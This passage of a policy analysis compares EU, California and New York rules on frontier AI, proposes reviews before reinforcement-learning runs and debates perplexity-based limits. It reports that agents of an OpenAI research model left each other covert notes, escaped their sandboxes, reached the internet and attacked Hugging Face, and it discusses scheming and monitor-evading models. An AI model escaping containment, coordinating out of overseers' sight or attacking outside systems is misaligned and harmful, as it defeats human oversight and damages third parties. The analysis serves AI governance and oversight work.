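It is harder to determine how the Act treats a model that never reaches the market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Under *Recital 97*, the duties for models should not apply to a developer's own model if the developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission infers in its *General FAQ* that using a model for internal processes that are essential to such a product can count as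 placing it on the market.

Apollo Research argues for a broad reading. It points out that staff rarely use a model on its own, because the developer has usually built it into a system with tools and permissions. Under Recital 97, a developer that puts such a system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. The argument is fairly strong for an agent that writes much of the code in a company's products. It is weaker for a research model like the one most responsible for the July attack, which OpenAI had no plans to release. A US developer could also argue that work by its staff in California has nothing to do with the Union market. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question authoritatively.

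The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its first large pretraining run, as the law firm Freshfields explains, and *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* adds that some duties apply from then on. This seems to conflict with the exclusion for research. One way to reconcile the two is to treat a planned release as the event that brings a model under the Act. The developer would then have to manage the model's risks from the start of training.

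### What the EU code adds before release

The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out the safety and security chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The code is voluntary, but a developer that does not follow it must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

A company that signs the code must approve a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy within five business days. The company must complete the full risk assessment before release, and it also runs lighter evaluations throughout the model's life at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training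 or when a new group of users is added.

The code also includes a go/no-go rule. A company may continue with "the development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" of a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Of the rules in the three jurisdictions, this one most resembles a pre-startup review, because it applies to training and internal use as well as release. As at a plant, the company makes the decision itself. It also sets the level of acceptable risk, though it must justify that level and include a safety margin.

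The company must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable, what would invalidate that conclusion and how it decided to proceed. The report must also cover any use of the model in developing, overseeing or testing other models. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. So the AI Office might see the detailed test results three weeks after the public starts using the model.

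A company that deliberately changes a model already on the market must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the change, much as a plant must complete its management of change procedure before altering equipment.

The code's incident rules fit the July attack better than California's do. Under the code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI staff linked the Hugging Face breach to their agents on 20 July, so if the code applied, an initial report would have been due by 25 July.

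### The four events compared

The table shows what each jurisdiction requires of a large developer at each event. The EU column combines the Act with the code.

| Event | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A published safety framework, but no filing for each run | The same, plus a disclosure statement about the company | Notification within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing the model will meet it. The company continues only if it finds the risks acceptable |
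| Evaluation | No filing before a test. Giving a model to outside testers is not deployment | Same as California | No filing before a test. Lighter evaluations take place throughout the model's life |
| Internal use | A framework that covers the decision to use a model extensively, and summaries to the state every three months | Same as California, but the state must agree to any other schedule | Duties depend on whether the use counts as placing on the market. Under the code, use continues only if the company finds the risks acceptable |
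| Release | A transparency report before or at release | Same as California | A full risk assessment before release, and a Model Report by release or up to 15 business days later |

None of these rules requires government approval before any of the four events. California and New York require the company to make disclosures and comply with a framework it wrote itself. The EU code also requires the company to reach its own favourable decision.

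### How OpenAI applies the rules

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, is the company's official framework under SB 53 and a public summary of the one it maintains under the EU code. OpenAI applies it to externally deployed models. It covers internal deployment only "in some cases", which it does not specify, and only for the risk that a model gets around oversight.

This is narrower than California's wording. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, *including* the risk that a model circumvents oversight. An employee who used a model to help build a biological weapon would also create a catastrophic risk, even if the model only followed instructions. OpenAI has other protections against this, including misuse safeguards for its staff, but describes them elsewhere.

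The document in which a company makes a promise can affect whether anyone can enforce it. Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its official framework. OpenAI's dissent reports, its senior leaders' vetoes and Control Room come from other documents, so abandoning them would not obviously violate the duty to follow the framework. SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Even so, a cautious company has a reason to keep its official framework general and put its most ambitious promises elsewhere.

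The framework is also clearer about release than about earlier steps. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added safeguards that reduce the risk enough. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve continued development and internal use "where applicable", but it does not explain what happens to internal use when the risk is too high. OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, for example when it releases an updated model or suspects a change in risk. The EU code's examples, by contrast, include stages of training. The unredacted framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office under the code could be more specific.

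### The White House Accord

The United States has no equivalent federal law. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) as a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with the president on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

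These deadlines are calendar dates that apply whether or not a company is about to train, test or release a model. The companies must also choose their auditors up to a month before the standards are due. A company that missed a deadline would break a public promise but not a law.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, require a company to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can also test a model itself when a company's information is insufficient or the Commission's scientific panel raises an alert, and it can fine a company that refuses access.

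The AI Office has so far preferred technical discussions with companies to formal enforcement. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these discussions the Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. The European Commission's August 2026 announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, mentions no action against a developer. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

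In California, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. New York will allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. The maximum EU fine would be about $15 million for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to count as large. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), described California in November 2026 as still making its first decisions about how to implement SB 53. The report's summary mentions no penalties.

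Employees may be able to alert a regulator before any document is due. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers. A regulator could learn of a problem during training through either route, but only if an employee notices it and is willing to report it.

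### Proposals for change

Singer and colleagues want California to build up independent evaluation, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Some of the authors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic and the California office that receives the reports. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single format for internal-use risk reports that would satisfy all three jurisdictions. The reports would focus on a company's most capable or riskiest internal model, and the company would share signs of a threat from its own staff mainly with regulators, in confidence.

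In December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a successful court challenge could block one. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later, but it began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on schedule.

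SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The list does not include "deploy", so the annual review could change which companies the law covers without reconsidering when their main duty begins.

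## Where startup falls: proposals to move the review earlier

California and New York require the fullest disclosure when a developer releases a model, so an unreleased model can do harm without triggering it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued for earlier checks in January 2025, eighteen months before the Hugging Face attack. It compares testing before release to crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices, which suit products whose main risk is to the customer. A powerful model can endanger people who have never used it, even before its release.

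### Harm from an unreleased model

Someone could steal the model's parameters and use them to do harm. An employee could misuse the model in secret. The model could also act on its own, for instance by sabotaging research, copying its parameters to outside computers or persuading people to help it. METR noted that a model could start acting on its own even during training.

These dangers begin at different times. A developer needs its security in place before training produces parameters worth stealing, and the risk of theft lasts as long as it keeps them. METR points out that a company can withdraw a model from its customers, but that halting work on the model does not prevent its theft. Employee misuse becomes possible when the first employee gets access. A model can act on its own once it has tools, which it often gets during reinforcement learning.

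The July attack confirmed METR's warning about models that act on their own, but the argument about theft and employee misuse still rests mainly on reasoning. As a minimum, METR recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. Testing at that point would have been too late in July. But METR also wanted developers to forecast a model's capabilities, avoid building one their safeguards could not handle, and improve their monitoring.

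### Drawing the line at internal deployment

Three months later, Apollo Research set out a plan for governing models that only their developers use. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available "for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Such a system may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public version. The company is also likely to use the system for its most valuable work, including AI research.

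They mainly fear that a company will unknowingly let a scheming model, one that covertly pursues its own goals, take over part of that research. The model could then gain resources unnoticed. They also worry that a few people with exclusive access could gain enough power to disrupt democratic institutions. They expected companies to keep more of their best models to themselves, and Anthropic's Model 2 fits that prediction.

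Stix and colleagues recommend that a developer test a model for scheming before internal use and give staff different levels of access according to need. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team would use technical monitoring and human review to supervise decisions and enforce the rules. The developer would also write a system card before internal deployment and share it with selected staff and government agencies. At OpenAI, such a standing team might have connected the message board that some staff saw in May with the alarm in June.

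The definition is broad enough that internal deployment could begin with the first evaluation, since a researcher who tests an unfinished model has access to it. A company that wanted to delay its review could instead argue that internal deployment begins when employees start using the model for ordinary work, perhaps weeks later.

Stix and colleagues looked for precedents in industries where a product can be dangerous before anyone sells it. They focused mainly on biological agents and toxins, new chemical substances and new pesticides, because harm from these can spread quickly, widely and irreversibly. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the government before it may possess certain dangerous pathogens. A company must normally notify the EPA at least 90 days before it manufactures a new chemical.

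These are useful precedents for a review before release, but US chemical law conditionally exempts small quantities that a company makes only for research. A similar exemption for AI would have covered the research model that attacked Hugging Face. Research on a new chemical can be fairly safe if the chemist makes only a few grams. A frontier model has no obvious equivalent of a few grams, although a developer can limit the model's tools and the number of copies running.

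### How a nuclear reactor starts

Stix and colleagues also list research on nuclear reactors among their comparison industries. A new power reactor starts in several stages, and a review can precede each one. Staff first test the pumps, valves and controls without nuclear fuel. They then load the fuel while neutron-absorbing material prevents a chain reaction. At first criticality, they let the reaction just sustain itself at very low power and compare their measurements with the designers' predictions. They then raise the power in steps, running tests at each level before going higher. Countries differ in how many of these stages need separate permission from the regulator.

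With this approach, nobody has to decide at fuel loading whether the reactor will behave well at full power. A developer could likewise approve a short reinforcement learning run on a sealed network, examine the records, and then approve a longer run or one with more tools or agents.

A reactor, like a model, also remains hazardous after it is shut down. Used fuel stays radioactive and keeps giving off heat, and a trained model's parameters are still worth stealing.

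However, physicists can predict how a reactor will respond to a small increase in power much better than anyone can predict how a model will respond to more training. A small trial may also leave out the conditions that cause the harm, such as the large number of agents behind the July attack. Staged approval would therefore limit the damage from surprises more reliably than it would prevent them.

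### Four candidates for startup

A developer could hold its review before any of four events:

- **The start of a reinforcement learning run:** the model first attempts tasks for a reward.
- **The first evaluation with tools:** staff first test a version of the model that can run commands or operate other software.
- **The first internal use:** employees outside the team developing and testing the model begin using it for their own work.
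- **External release:** customers or the public first get access.

The table applies each event to Internal Model 1, the research model most responsible for the July attack.

| Event | When the review would have fallen due | What reviewers could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a reinforcement learning run | In May or June, before the run began | How the sandboxes and the shared service worked, and what other developers had reported about their models. If the run began after 12 May, possibly also that agents were leaving each other notes |
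| First evaluation with tools | By 26 June at the latest, when the ExploitGym test was under way | That agents in training had built a message board and reached the internet |
| First internal use | Probably after the attack, if at all, because the model was still in research | The attack itself |
| External release | Never, because OpenAI had no plans to release the model | Nothing, because there would have been no review |

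The model learned to look for ways out of its sandbox during the reinforcement learning run, so only a review before the run would have preceded that behaviour. The reviewers would have known nothing about how this model behaved, but they could have examined the sandbox and the shared service. They might have asked whether one agent could leave a message for another in the service, and someone could have tested it. Anthropic's April account of how Mythos Preview got around restrictions was another warning.

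Before ExploitGym, staff had much better evidence for a review, from May, but by then the model had already been training in those conditions. Reviewers could have insisted on tighter containment or a different model, but they could not have undone what the original model had learned.

A developer therefore has good reason to hold both reviews. But neither would have been due on 7 July, because OpenAI was resuming an evaluation that had already begun. The US plant rule has the same gap for restarts. To close this gap, a developer would need to treat a restart after a security repair as a new startup, as BP's policy did for restarts after maintenance.

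The approval for a training run also has to lapse if its assumptions prove wrong. A careful review in early May might have accepted the sandbox, but by 26 May agents had reached the internet. If the approval had depended on agents having no internet access, that discovery should have stopped the run.

### Whether reviewers can know enough

A developer can't measure the abilities of a model it has not yet trained. Small training runs allow fairly good forecasts of how well a larger model will predict text, but they are a much poorer guide to which tasks it can do. Some tests also need a model that can already follow instructions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices simulate steps towards a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. Evaluators then compare how often each group succeeds.

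Tests of finished models are also becoming less conclusive. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

This is a strong objection to approving a release before training, but a much weaker one to reviewing the training environment. Reviewers do not need to know whether a model will be good at biology to check that its sandbox has no route to the internet. They can assume it will be somewhat better at escaping than the best existing model, and ask whether the containment and alarms would still be adequate. They could be wrong about how much better, so it makes sense to check the model's abilities at points during the run and stop training if they exceed what the reviewers assumed.

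### Whether development has a beginning

Development is also more continuous than these four events suggest. Staff may add tasks to a run, resume it from an earlier version or retrain the resulting model for another purpose. If only new runs needed a review, a developer could keep extending an old one to avoid review, but if every change needed one, staff would soon sign the forms without reading them.

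Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, face a similar problem. They want to limit how much computing power companies spend on making AI more capable, so they must decide which work counts. They argue that a definition should hold up even if companies relabel their work to avoid it, and that including some harmless work is better than missing work that speeds up AI. They ignore activities that use little computing power.

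Their approach could be adapted to reviews, but computing power alone would be a poor trigger because a small change to an agent's network access can matter more than another month of training. A better rule would require a new review when a run exceeds its approved computing power, or when staff change its tools, network access or the number of agents that can interact. This would resemble the plant rule's requirement to review significant modifications. The developer would first need to record the approved conditions, and would still have to decide which changes were significant.

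### The cost of waiting

Every review takes time, and a developer may fear that its rivals will use that time to get ahead. Stix and colleagues describe a possible "winner takes all" dynamic in which the company whose AI systems are best at AI research improves its models fastest and extends its lead. If they are right, delaying internal use could set a company back more than delaying release.

Skipping a review can also cause delays. OpenAI's pause in September lasted eleven days and came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Testing the DNS route, the detector and the automatic stop before the run would probably have taken less time. Anthropic's first review before internal use took only 24 hours, although it missed a good deal. But a review delays every run, while only some unreviewed runs end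 in a long pause, so these cases don't show that reviews save time overall.

A shared rule would put a careful company at less of a disadvantage, provided its rivals followed it. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would find it difficult to get all the frontier developers to agree on how to slow down together. Without such an agreement, a developer can still adopt the less demanding checks, such as testing whether its emergency stop works.

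### A threshold based on predicting text

A shared rule would also need a measure that applies to every company, just as a threshold quantity applies to every plant with the same chemical. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using perplexity on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training.

At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss for a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. The model's loss on the whole text, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these losses, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. Lower values mean better prediction. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity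 of 2.

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI tested its models on its internal source code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. He also expects models at that level to recognise tests more often and current alignment checks to work less well.

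He therefore wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a suitable milestone is a successor to the software that monitors a model's chain of thought. He also wants shared standards for evaluating such models and testing their safety cases by the time anyone first uses them.

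On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the thresholds could change over time. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

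*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the essay, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, since a company that accepted the principle would at least have to justify going further. But until developers agree on a number and a milestone, nobody can tell whether a company has broken the rule.

Perplexity is attractive mainly because developers can measure it during pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins and before the model has tools. If a model crossed a limit, they could hold a review before it ran any commands. They can also forecast perplexity from smaller training runs, so they could anticipate the review.

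Perplexity also has an advantage over the usual measure, the number of operations used in training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's law sets its threshold at 10²⁶, and a fixed threshold will cover fewer of the dangerous models as training becomes more efficient.

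### Comparing models fairly

Perplexity scores from different companies may not be comparable, whereas a pound of chlorine is the same at every plant. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. This lowers the perplexity per token of Anthropic's models and would make them look closer to a limit.

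Suppose one model divides a document into 1,300 tokens and has an average loss of 0.80, while another divides it into 1,600 tokens and has an average loss of 0.65. Both have a total loss of 1,040, so they predicted the document equally well. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models the same score, and OpenAI employees replied that this adjustment would be easy.

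Choosing the text is harder. Other companies can't use OpenAI's private code, and a public collection could end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. An outside body could keep a secret collection and run the test itself, but companies would have to give it access to models they have just finished pretraining.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets them out.

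Loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

OpenAI's own figures support this objection. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The models differed greatly in what they could do, so nearly all of that progress must have come from training after pretraining. Pretraining has since improved quickly again, so loss is more informative about recent models than about those of 2024 and 2025.

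Kaplan also worries that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. The company would give up almost nothing by doing this. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most other measures, but agrees that a company that knew the test data could easily do so. Making the loss look worse would leave the model just as dangerous, whereas a plant that cuts its chlorine stock to stay below the threshold does become safer.

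The third drawback may be the most serious. Limiting only pretraining would give developers a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. The July attack fits this concern, given what OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded.

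A limit on loss would probably not have stopped Internal Model 1 either. In November, Pachocki still described the range from 0.70 to 0.68 as something to expect in future. A first limit set in that range would have allowed a model from the summer to continue, however it behaved in training.

Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are more closely related to the dangers that METR and Apollo Research described, but they become available later. A developer can measure a model's ability after reinforcement learning only once that training is done, and can observe how much the model speeds up research only once staff use it. Loss is therefore more useful for deciding when a training run needs extra scrutiny, while Kaplan's measures are more useful for deciding whether staff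 may use the resulting model. A model with an unremarkable loss would still need a review of its sandbox before reinforcement learning.
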